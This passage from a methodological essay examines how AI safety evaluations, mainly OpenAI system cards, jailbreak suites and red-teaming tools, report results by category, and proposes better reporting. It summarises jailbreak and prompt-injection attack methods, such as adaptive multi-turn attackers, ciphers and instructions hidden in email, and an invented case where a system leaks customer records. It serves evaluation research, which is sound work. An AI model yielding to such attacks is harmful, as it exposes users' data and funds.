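| Illicit, violent | 100%, 63.3% | 100%, 84.5% | 100%, 81.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100%, 93.9% | 99.0%, 86.2% | 100%, 96.7% |

Scores dropped by between 3.3 and 41 points from the first set to the second, with no change to the models. Knowing that the new set was harder was not enough to predict which categories would fall most. In the violent illicit category, all three models had perfect scores on the standard set, but GPT-4o and o4-mini scored 21 points apart on the new one.

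The other categories don't match between the two tables. The standard table has one row for hate, which combines harassment, threats and extremist propaganda, and the new table splits that row into four. Self-harm goes from one row to two, and personal data from two rows to one.

OpenAI sensibly gives no overall score for the Production Benchmarks, since the ranking would depend on how the categories were weighted. GPT-4o does better than o4-mini in six of the eleven categories, but o4-mini has the higher unweighted average, 82.6% to 81.2%, because it leads by 21 points in violent illicit requests and 17 in self-harm instructions.

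### Cases built around weak responses

In August 2025, OpenAI described the new conversations as more representative of production data, meaning what people send to its products. A reader could have concluded that GPT-4o gives unsafe answers to about 43% of ordinary requests about non-violent crime. By October, OpenAI was describing the set more carefully in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers sensitive conversations. The company explained that it had built the set around cases in which existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", and that error rates on it don't represent average traffic.

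That addendum compares the version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on August 15 with an October 3 update meant to improve responses to people in distress. OpenAI wrote two new tests for the comparison. The pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT).

Some of these gains probably come from the selection of cases. If the August version was among the models whose weak responses supplied the cases, it started at a disadvantage. OpenAI also estimated that the update had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, whereas failures on the two new tests fell by 90% and 95%. These figures measure somewhat different things, but a test built from old failures should show the larger improvement.

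The selected tests are still useful. A developer that wants to fix known weaknesses needs cases that show them, and a pass rate of 27% leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

### Which falls were noise

In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) compares it with two earlier models on the Production Benchmarks. It scored lower than gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, in four of eleven categories:

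| Category | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5-Codex | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 75.5% | 71.9% | −3.6 points |
| Self-harm instructions | 95.5% | 91.9% | −3.6 points |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.8% | 94.5% | −1.3 points |
| Extremism | 95.4% | 94.6% | −0.8 points |

OpenAI attributed the lower scores to "natural noise in the evaluation" but published no counts or intervals, so readers can't tell whether it was right. The claim is plausible for small categories. If the two models' results are treated as independent, a 3.6-point fall would become significant at about 1,150 cases in harassment and about 350 in self-harm instructions. The self-harm figure is lower because results vary less when the pass rate is close to 100%. A paired comparison could detect either fall with fewer cases.

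The addendum also has a small error. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5-Codex outperformed the older model o3 on all the baseline safety tests, but in the addendum's tables o3 is ahead on sexual content involving minors (95.7% to 94.5%) and on one of four categories of jailbreak (99.5% to 99.3%). These differences are tiny and may well be due to chance.

Two months later, OpenAI was more willing to report regressions. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledged "light regressions" in gpt-5.1-thinking for harassment (from 81.5% to 74.7%), hate (from 88.3% to 83.9%) and disallowed sexual content (from 90.6% to 89.5%). The score for sexual content involving minors, listed in a separate row, fell from 95.3% to 90.1%. OpenAI's wording may include that row, but someone who read only the text would not know that it had one of the largest falls in the table.

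For that release, OpenAI also measured how often the new models gave undesirable responses in sensitive conversations during trials with real users. On emotional reliance, gpt-5.1-thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks (78.5% against 81.2%) but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the second result. The two results can both be correct because few real conversations resemble the test conversations, which are typically very long and seeded with bad behaviour from earlier models that the new model has to break away from. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both kinds of result, since a weakness in extreme conversations may affect few people but harm them badly.

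### The same dated model, two weeks apart

The two dated versions of GPT-5 Instant appear in both the October addendum and the November card, 16 days apart. Because the dates identify the versions, an updated model is an unlikely explanation for any change in their scores. Here are five of the categories that kept their names, with the October score first and the November score second:

| Category | August 15 version | October 3 version |
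|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 93.3%, 92.2% | 92.5%, 97.8% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4%, 89.3% | 93.3%, 89.3% |
| Personal data | 87.6%, 96.6% | 90.8%, 100% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7%, 68.8% | 97.6%, 98.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6%, 86.2% | 95.9%, 96.1% |

Some of the conclusions about the update also change. The October figures show a 5.9-point improvement in responses to people who express an intent to harm themselves and no real change on extremism. The November figures show no change on self-harm intent and a 5.6-point improvement on extremism. On emotional reliance, the August version's score rose by 18 points although the model had not changed, which reduced the update's apparent benefit from 47 points to 30. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might evolve.

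The jailbreak results changed even more. OpenAI uses an adaptation of StrongReject, an academic test that inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. In October it reported scores in four categories, which ranged from 92.6% to 96.7% for the August version of the model and from 95.7% to 98.1% for the October version. In November it published one overall figure for each version, 68.3% and 85.0%. Even a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest category score, so the cases or the grading must have changed, although OpenAI described the test in almost the same way both times. Perhaps it began to insert the jailbreaks into harder requests. The new version of the test is clearly more informative, since the two models' scores now differ by almost 17 points, compared with at most about three in any category before.

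### GPT-5.1-thinking in three cards

OpenAI ran gpt-5.1-thinking on the Production Benchmarks for the model's own system card in November 2025. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) also include the model for comparison.

| Category | November 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 93.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Harassment | 74.7% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
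| Hate | 83.9% | 84.1% | 80.8% |
| Sexual content | 89.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.1% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Illicit, violent | 93.4% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 86.0% | 83.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The violence score falls by 13 points in five months, and the score for non-violent illicit requests rises by more than 15 points in seven weeks. OpenAI says older models' values may "vary slightly" from those it published at launch, but these two changes are too large to call slight. The scores could have changed because of an update to the model, different cases, a different grader, or chance.

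An update to the model is possible because OpenAI tests the latest versions of older models, and the name gpt-5.1-thinking has no date. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes the same problem in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI sells access to dated versions of GPT-5, but the card names only the model family, so an outside auditor can't tell which version produced the safety scores. An update is a less convincing explanation for the change in non-violent illicit requests, because gpt-5.2-thinking's score in that category also rose between March and April, from 92.3% to 99.3%. A change to the test or the grader would raise both scores at once, but updates would explain both increases only if OpenAI had updated both models in that period.

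Chance can't easily explain the largest changes either. Even if the category had only 50 cases, a rise from about 42 passes to 49 or 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But without the number of cases, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 4-point fall in harassment and the 4-point rise in sexual content are noise.

### Estimating the number of cases from the rounding

The cards give no case counts for these categories, but readers can partly infer them from the scores. If each case counts once as a pass or a fail, a category of ten cases can only produce scores that are multiples of 10%. OpenAI rounds scores to three decimal places, which rules out most small category sizes.

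In November the five models' violence scores were 0.946, 0.930, 0.829, 0.953 and 0.938. The smallest category that can produce all five has 129 cases, with 122, 120, 107, 123 and 121 passes. In April the four models in the table scored 0.800, 0.877, 0.831 and 0.846. The smallest category that can produce all four has 65 cases, with 52, 57, 54 and 55 passes. A random set of scores would fit a category this small less than one time in a thousand, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The April scores can't come from 129 cases.

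The violence category therefore seems to have shrunk by half, which would mean OpenAI removed or replaced many cases. Larger categories could also fit, and the estimate would fail if OpenAI averaged several responses per case. By this estimate, gpt-5.1-thinking passed 120 of 129 cases in November and 52 of 65 in April. The Wilson intervals, 87% to 96% and 69% to 88%, overlap slightly even though the scores are 13 points apart.

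The March table's three violence scores are 0.855, 0.909 and 0.831, and no category with fewer than 190 cases can produce all three. The third score, for gpt-5.4-thinking, fits the 65 cases used in April, but the first two, for the older models, do not. gpt-5.4-thinking also has the same score in March and April in all nine categories, while the older models' scores change in most of them. This could be because OpenAI tested gpt-5.4-thinking on the newer cases in March but took the older models' results from an earlier version of the set. That is only an inference from rounded figures, and OpenAI could also have produced a similar pattern by dropping some responses from the count.

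In the March card, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement from gpt-5.2-thinking to gpt-5.4-thinking on non-violent illicit requests, with scores of 92.3% and 100%. In April the same two models scored 99.3% and 100%, which reduced the difference from 7.7 points to 0.7. A significance test can't show that both models were given the same test, even if it rules out chance as the reason for a difference.

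### Grading errors and renamed categories

In the April card, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate, compared with 94.3% for gpt-5.4-thinking. OpenAI traced the low score to a problem with grading requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. OpenAI left the score in the table and added a note, which is better than quietly replacing it, although a corrected score next to the original would have been better still. The same mistake may have lowered the older models' scores, by an amount that readers can't work out.

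GPT-5.5 also fell from 100% to 92.5% on extremism. OpenAI stated that most of the regressions in the table were not significant, but did not name any that were. The smallest category that can produce 92.5% has 40 cases and three failures. With 40 cases, the fall could easily be due to chance, but if the category is several times larger, the fall is probably real.

Changes to the categories make longer comparisons harder. In October 2025 the table had separate rows for non-violent hate and threatening hate, but in November it had a single row for hate. "Harassment/threatening" became "harassment", "sexual/exploitative" became "sexual", and violence was added. By March 2026 the table no longer had a row for personal data, and the two self-harm rows had become one. OpenAI explained in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it continually improves its tests and categories and reruns a recent model as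 a baseline. Readers can therefore compare each new model with the one before it, but they can't assume that "harassment" means the same thing in the 2025 and 2026 tables.

OpenAI also changed the unit of measurement for mental health and emotional reliance. In 2025 it judged the final response in a fixed conversation. Its newer tests use a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes, and the score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. On emotional reliance, gpt-5.1-thinking scored 78.5% on the old test and 85.7% on the new one. OpenAI considers the new test more rigorous, so the higher score may be partly due to the change in unit. A model that breaks policy in one of its ten messages scores 90% for that conversation, but it would score zero if a single violation failed the whole conversation.

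### Challenging and representative prompts

In March 2026, OpenAI began publishing a second table for forbidden content, based on prompts that represent ordinary use. It took a sample of recent conversations with gpt-5.2-thinking, removed identifying details, and had gpt-5.4-thinking write a new final response to each. An automated system then labelled the responses, and OpenAI estimated how often each model would break each policy.

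The table below compares failure rates on challenging and representative prompts, with gpt-5.2-thinking first and gpt-5.4-thinking second. The figures for challenging prompts are from the April card, and those for representative prompts are from the March card.

| Category | Challenging prompts, failures per 100 | Representative prompts, failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0, 21.0 | 55.9, 46.6 |
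| Sexual content | 6.0, 6.7 | 59.5, 47.1 |
| Hate | 7.3, 5.7 | 27.1, 20.1 |
| Violence | 12.3, 16.9 | 10.8, 13.3 |

gpt-5.4-thinking fails about 450 times as often on the challenging harassment prompts as on the representative ones, and about 1,270 times as often for violence. Violence ranks second-worst of the four categories on the challenging prompts but best on the representative ones. On sexual content and harassment, the newer model does slightly worse than the older one on the challenging prompts but better on the representative ones.

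The representative column is closer to what an ordinary user will see, while the challenging column is more useful for judging what happens when someone pushes the model hard. It also takes far fewer cases to show an improvement in a category with 20 failures per 100 cases than in one with 50 per 100,000. OpenAI uses the representative estimates mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour before a release.

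The representative estimates have problems too, because each depends on the traffic OpenAI sampled, and that traffic changes. The March estimates start from conversations with gpt-5.2-thinking, while the April estimates for GPT-5.5 start from conversations with gpt-5.4-thinking. In April OpenAI added a useful check by having gpt-5.4-thinking rewrite responses in its own past conversations. If the method worked perfectly, the new responses would break policy as often as the originals. The rates differed, and OpenAI says the method is still experimental and sometimes has significant biases. This check is similar to a bridge run, but for the measuring method, and other developers could copy it with little effort.

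### Harder attacks

OpenAI made a similar change to its tests of deliberate attacks before releasing gpt-5.4-thinking. It replaced its StrongReject test with conversations in which an attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates over several turns. It also ran two older models on the new test. On that test, gpt-5.2-thinking did much better than gpt-5.1-thinking, and gpt-5.4-thinking did a little better than gpt-5.2-thinking.

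The prompt injection results in the same card have a different weakness, because OpenAI took the test attacks from data it had also used for training. It warned that the scores don't measure resistance to new attacks. On attacks hidden in connected services such as email, gpt-5.1-thinking scored 78.1% and gpt-5.4-thinking scored 99.8%. In April, gpt-5.1-thinking scored 64.9% and gpt-5.4-thinking still scored 99.8%, so the apparent improvement was 13 points larger.

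OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the most recent in the series, contains the clearest warning so far about comparing cards. OpenAI writes that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The only older models' scores suitable for comparison are those in the new tables. The metric, previously called *not_unsafe*, is now called safe completion rate and also covers the actions a model takes.

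The Astra card reports 95% confidence intervals for its test of known jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts and were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, should be expected to score lower. The intervals account for chance but not for this selection of prompts, so even with them, the gap between Astra and its predecessors is not a fair measure of progress. A related problem is that a model may learn only to recognise the style of the attacker used to produce its training data. To address this, OpenAI had a separate attacker, not used for training data, write half of the prompts. A model with this problem should do noticeably worse on that half.

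A second test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI reports the pass rate for different numbers of attempts, so readers can see how quickly the rate falls as the attacker keeps trying.

OpenAI also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. On the automated attacks that replaced them, the pass rate against instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This 3.6-point rise is an 18-fold drop in the failure rate, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the companion test, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated.

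OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also runs regression tests on Astra to check that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. These tests serve the same purpose as core cases and have the same weakness if the developer has trained on them.

### Attacks from a public arena

Competitions can supply attacks that the developer didn't write. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, runs an online arena where people try to hijack AI agents by prompt injection. For the Astra card, Gray Swan tested two models on 1,810 selected attacks from its arenas in the first and second quarters of 2026. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tool use, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments.

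With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages over the harmful behaviours that the attackers were trying to cause. If every behaviour were equally easy to cause, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. But some behaviours are usually easier to cause than others, so the true averages per attempt are probably higher. The same variation explains why CAISI's average rose so slowly over 25 attempts.

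The main strength of the comparison is that it uses the same attacks for both models. But people wrote the attacks months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra, and a new round against Astra would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also says the Astra version in this test had its safeguards enabled. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran without equivalent safeguards, some of the difference comes from the safeguards rather than the model.

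An arena that adds new attacks every few months has the same problem as a growing test suite. Testing both models on a fixed selection of attacks from past rounds, as Gray Swan did here, solves this problem as long as the selection remains difficult.

### What outsiders can check

All these figures except Gray Swan's come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, with its own cases and graders. They are good evidence that a score can change by 10 points or more when only the test changes, because a company has little reason to invent a fall in its own results. They are weaker evidence that newer models are safer, because OpenAI chooses the cases, trains its models with similar material and decides which comparisons to publish. But it has published several unflattering results, including the regressions in gpt-5.1-thinking.

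Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. The Production Benchmarks come from real conversations, so there are good privacy reasons not to publish them, and developers could also train on them if they were published. *Silent Updates* identifies two further obstacles. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service rather than to particular model versions, so an outsider can't establish which policy was in force when OpenAI ran a test. Its terms of use also restrict benchmarking by competitors, who are among those best equipped to check the results.

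OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty without releasing any conversations. For each category, it could publish the number of cases, how many had changed since the last card, the dated version of each model, and whether each score came from a new run or an old one. Readers could then have worked out why gpt-5.1-thinking's violence score fell from 93% to 80%.

Corrections to published results need the same treatment. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding that it had configured them wrongly. It also updated some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions. A dated change log at the top of the card records both changes, so anyone who copied the earlier figures can see that they are out of date.

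## How benchmarks, tools and templates report results by category

Researchers who publish red-team suites usually state how many cases each category contains, but OpenAI does not in its system cards. The numbers are often small. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has ten forbidden requests in each of ten categories, and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten in each of 44. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has much larger categories. *AgentHarm* (2024) describes a suite of harmful tasks for agents.

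| Suite | Total cases | Categories | Cases per category | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 | 26% |
| AgentHarm (unique tasks) | 110 | 11 | 10 on average | 26% |
| The 160 prompts reviewed by Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 | 16 | 10 | 26% |
| HarmBench | 510 | 4 | 100 to 200 | 3.0% to 1.5% |

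The last column is the exact one-sided 95% bound for a category in which the system passes every case.

*AgentHarm* also has 330 augmented tasks, three for every unique one, which bring the average to 40 tasks per category. If the augmented tasks are variations on the unique ones, they add less information than 330 independent tasks would. With four related tasks in each group and a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 40 tasks would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

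Mazeika and colleagues sort every HarmBench request both by seven types of harm and by four types of test: 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, 100 that refer to an accompanying text and 110 that refer to an image. The copyright requests have their own grader, which checks directly whether the model produced the protected material. A gap between the copyright rate and another category's rate may therefore come partly from the difference in graders.

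SafetyBench, one of the suites that Kaur examines, has a Chinese version with 300 questions in each of seven categories. But these are multiple-choice questions about safety, so they don't measure resistance to attacks.

### What ten prompts per category looked like in practice

Xie and colleagues made their categories equal in size because earlier datasets were uneven. In the ten they examined, prompts about fraud were more than three times as common as prompts about self-harm. The weight of each subject still depends on how finely the researchers divided it. Hate speech and crime cover 24 of the 44 categories and make up 55% of the overall score, while unqualified advice on subjects such as law covers five and makes up 11%.

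Their main chart gives a compliance rate for each of 56 models in each of 44 categories, without intervals. Each of these 2,464 rates comes from ten prompts. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the prompts overall. If its true rate were 30% in every category, it would still, by chance, comply with none of the ten prompts or at least six of them in about three categories. Some of GPT-4o's differences between categories are certainly real, but readers can't tell which ones from its row of the chart alone.

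Averaging over models doesn't solve this problem. In the three categories that models refused most often, including harassment, the average compliance rate was between 9% and 11%. Each average covers 560 responses, but all of them are to the same ten prompts. An average of 10% could mean that every model answers one unusually mild prompt and refuses the other nine.

Patterns that hold across several related categories are more convincing. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten prompts in each of the five advice categories. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound on its compliance rate is 5.8% across all 50 prompts, compared with 26% for any one category. A team with many small categories could publish the counts for each and calculate intervals only for a few broader groups chosen in advance.

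Chao and colleagues give no error bars for JailbreakBench because, they explain, they set the models to produce the same response every time, so results hardly change between runs. This removes most of the random variation between runs but not the variation that comes from the choice of cases. The runs still weren't perfectly repeatable, since using a hosting service instead of their own computers changed some attack success rates by up to 3 percentage points.

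JailbreakBench also has a real example of core and added cases. Chao and colleagues took 45 of its 100 requests from two older collections and wrote the other 55 themselves. They report success rates separately for each source, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages. Both attacks target Vicuna, an openly available model.

| Attack method | Older requests | New requests | All 100 requests |
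|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37 of 45 (82%) | 32 of 55 (58%) | 69% |
| GCG | 36 of 45 (80%) | 44 of 55 (80%) | 80% |

PAIR's success rate against Vicuna was 82% on the older requests and 69% on the full set, a drop that a reader would mistake for Vicuna becoming more resistant. GCG's rate didn't change, so the new requests weren't harder for every attack. The other two attacks in the study did 14 and 16 points worse on the new requests. Chao and colleagues think the likely reason is that the sources contain different mixes of categories.

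They also found that GCG succeeded slightly less often than earlier studies had reported, which they attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter grader. The explanation is plausible, but both changed at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which other suites could copy. The PAIR attack failed on all 100 harmful requests against Llama 2. But Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. A model that refuses nearly everything would score well in a category table that covers only harmful requests.

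### Cases that don't measure what the category is called

Even with plenty of cases, a category's rate can mislead because of what the cases contain. According to its creators, the 160-prompt set succeeded without any jailbreak 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 52% of the time against Vicuna. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many don't ask for anything a policy forbids. Some adult-content prompts ask how people use dating apps or how paid subscriptions work.

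In the political category, they found one clear violation, seven borderline prompts and two harmless ones, using the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the original study. Many of the borderline prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, but name no candidate or audience. The policy banned campaign material aimed at particular groups, so a generic template might not break it. Two of the prompts don't mention politics, and Llama 3 treated one as a marketing question.

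Llama 3's responses show how much the category rate depends on such judgements. It refused the one clear violation, asked for more information on the two harmless prompts, and gave some kind of answer to all seven borderline prompts. If every one of those seven answers counts as a failure, its pass rate is 30%, and if none does, its pass rate is 100%. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 10 is 11% to 60%, so its upper end is well below the 100% that the more lenient judgement gives. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by having two people check each case against the written policy before the first run, then rewriting or removing any cases they disagree on.

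Developers also differ on what a model should refuse. GPT-4o complied with most SORRY-Bench prompts asking for advice on adult subjects, and OpenAI's published rules for its models allow such advice. Xie and colleagues therefore describe their results as compliance rather than failure and suggest that users of the suite choose the categories they care about.

A model can pass a case because it doesn't understand the request. Xie and colleagues rewrote their prompts in 20 ways, including ciphers. With one simple cipher, compliance fell from 35% to 2% for Llama 3 70B but rose from 30% to 46% for GPT-4o. Most models couldn't follow the encoded prompts and often replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. A developer who replaces a weak model with a more capable one may therefore see the pass rate on encoded text fall, even though the old model's passes weren't evidence of safety. A separate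 count of responses that show no understanding would help.

Comparing categories is also difficult because the cases in one may be harder than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the comparison as reasonable when the cases in both categories come from what people actually ask a deployed system, because the rates then show which kind of harm happens more readily in real use. Few small suites can meet that condition.

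### How software tools calculate category rates

Automated red-teaming tools calculate category rates by default, and a team may publish these rates without checking how the tool calculated them. Strands Agents groups results by risk category or by attack strategy. For each group, it returns the name, the number of attacks, the average score, the pass rate and the number of errors. This makes it easy to publish counts, but the output doesn't include an uncertainty interval.

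The attack count can mislead when an attack ends in an error, because the pass rate excludes that attack while the count appears to include it. In the toolkit's sample output with one error, the system withstood one of the two prompt injection attacks, and the other ended in an error. The format suggested in the documentation would show this as 100% defended with two attacks, although only one attack produced a verdict. In the version of the sample without the error, the second attack succeeded and the pass rate was 50%.

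Counting passes in the individual results can also give the wrong rate, because the toolkit marks an errored attack as passed. For the whole sample, that count gives three out of six, or 50%, but the correct figure leaves out the errored attack and is two out of five, or 40%. The documentation warns users to check a separate status field instead.

Errors may not be spread evenly across categories. Some occur because the attacker model refuses to attack, which probably happens most often with the worst harms, so those categories would lose the most cases. A report should therefore give the number of errors in each category, and the team should rerun the affected cases if it can.

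The average score can hide a breach. In the sample without errors, the two prompt injections scored 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average of 0.25 looks fairly safe, but the grader counted the second as a breach. Each result's severity rating, from low to critical, would be a better guide to what to read first.

Strands Agents calculates its overall rate by pooling all attacks that finished, while Inspect can also average the groups' rates. Two teams could get the same results on the same cases and publish different overall rates, so a report should state which average it uses.

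The Strands Agents documentation advises developers to keep the cases that caused breaches and rerun them after every change, which is a good way to catch old problems that return. It also treats a case that changes from breach to defended as proof that a fix worked, but such a case may have passed by luck. A case that fails half the time would pass five runs in a row only 3% of the time, so a few reruns make the check much stronger.

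A team should keep the result of every attempt, whatever tool it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Correcting comparisons of such rates afterwards usually requires a record of each attempt's result.

### Kaur's audit and template

Developers' documents often contain less than these tools produce. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. No result included the information needed to account for related prompts. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents it covers all predate the GPT-6 Astra card, which includes intervals for one of its tests.

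Reports on tests by outside organisations are no more consistent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their templates, content and style vary between audits, auditors and developers. System cards often mention outside evaluators without much detail about their methods, and some analyses suggest that reporting quality has declined.

To improve matters, Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields. Evaluators would fill it in once per category and per model before using a clean result in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The main fields cover:

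- the category, the threat it represents, and whether the evaluators used fixed prompts or an adaptive attack
- what counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes and the number of responses per prompt
- the upper bound on the failure rate, the correlation between related prompts, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect
- how often the same procedure succeeds against systems known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones
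- how well the prompts represent real use, and how the system does on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks
- the strongest claim that the result supports

One field asks for the strength of evidence that the decision requires. Kaur derives this from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe system is *L* times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe are *O* before the test, then

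required change in the odds = *L* × *O*

If the odds start even and one error is 100 times as bad as the other, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from 1%, and 40 to distinguish 10% from 20%. People will disagree about how bad each error is, so a report can publish the factor by which its results shift the odds and let readers apply their own threshold.

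The field on real use exists because public suites may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, prompts within the suites scored more than three times as high against each other as against the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the suites could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

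Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting what developers already have. This is true of the counts, but other fields require new work, such as testing the attack procedure on a system known to be unsafe, rewording the prompts and trying kinds of attack the evaluators have not used before.

The reporting template also has an ambiguity that affects small suites. It uses *m* for the number of responses per prompt and again in the formula for effective sample size, where the paper earlier used it for the average number of prompts in a related group. In the earlier example of ten prompts from two prompt templates, a team that ran each prompt once and followed the reporting template literally would enter *m* = 1 and get an effective sample size of ten instead of about three. A separate field for the number of prompt templates would fix this.

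The template's length is a serious burden for a small team. Two systems and five categories would need ten forms with 220 entries in total, more than three for every case in the 60-case suite. But Kaur designed the template for clean results, and System A passed every case in only one of its five categories. It makes sense to complete the full form when a category's clean result matters to a release decision, and to use something much shorter for everything else.

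### A short report on Systems A and B

A useful report on the invented suite fits on about a page. Suppose the table shows B's results by category, and each case has a label, such as PI-05 for the fifth prompt injection. The team could then publish the following.

> Suite version 2 has 60 cases, of which 40 are unchanged from version 1 (core) and 20 are new (added). We ran A and B on all 60 in the same week, with one attempt per case and the same grader and settings. There were no errors. Two people read every response without knowing which system had produced it. We wrote the added cases before running either system on them and kept them all. The 20 prompt injections come from eight templates, and no other cases share a template.

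| Category | Core cases, A | Core cases, B | Added cases, A | Added cases, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | none | none |
| Role-play | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | none | none |
| Encoded text | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | none | none |
| Prompt injection | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Multi-turn | none | none | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
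| Pass rate | 90% | 95% | 45% | 50% |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 77% to 96% | 83% to 99% | 26% to 66% | 30% to 70% |

> On the core cases, B passed RP-07, PI-02 and PI-09, which A had failed, but failed PI-05, which A had passed. On the added cases, B passed PI-13, PI-18 and MT-06, which A had failed, but failed PI-16 and MT-02, which A had passed. Two cases had severe failures. In PI-05, B sent a customer's records to an outside address. We ran this case ten more times on each system, and B failed eight times while A never failed, so B has a new weakness to this attack. In MT-09, both systems gave detailed help with a seriously harmful request. B's 80% on version 2 is lower than A's 90% on version 1 because version 2 has harder cases, and B did slightly better than A on the cases that both versions share. On cases like those, B could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 16 points better than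 A, so the results don't show that B is safer.

The table gives no percentages for individual categories, because a change from 9 to 10 passes would look like a 10-point improvement. The Wilson intervals treat cases as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow for the totals that include prompt injections. The 7-point loss and 16-point gain are the limits of a Bonett–Price interval for the paired difference. Calculating this interval requires the list of changed cases as well as the totals. The conclusions are about generalized accuracy, as NIST uses the term.

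A script can produce the table, the intervals and the lists of changed cases, but people have to describe the severe failures and write the conclusions. They also have to decide before the run what counts as severe, or they may be tempted to downgrade an embarrassing failure afterwards.

The headline "Pass rate fell from 90% to 80%" would use two correct figures but suggest that B is worse. The bridge run would support the headline "Pass rate rose from 75% to 80%". Neither headline would include PI-05, the only difference between the two systems that the tests establish with any confidence. If the difference between the reruns were due to chance, a split as uneven as eight failures to none would occur less than once in a thousand times. A one-sentence summary could read "B passed 38 of the 40 unchanged cases, compared with 36 for A, but has a new and serious weakness to one prompt injection."
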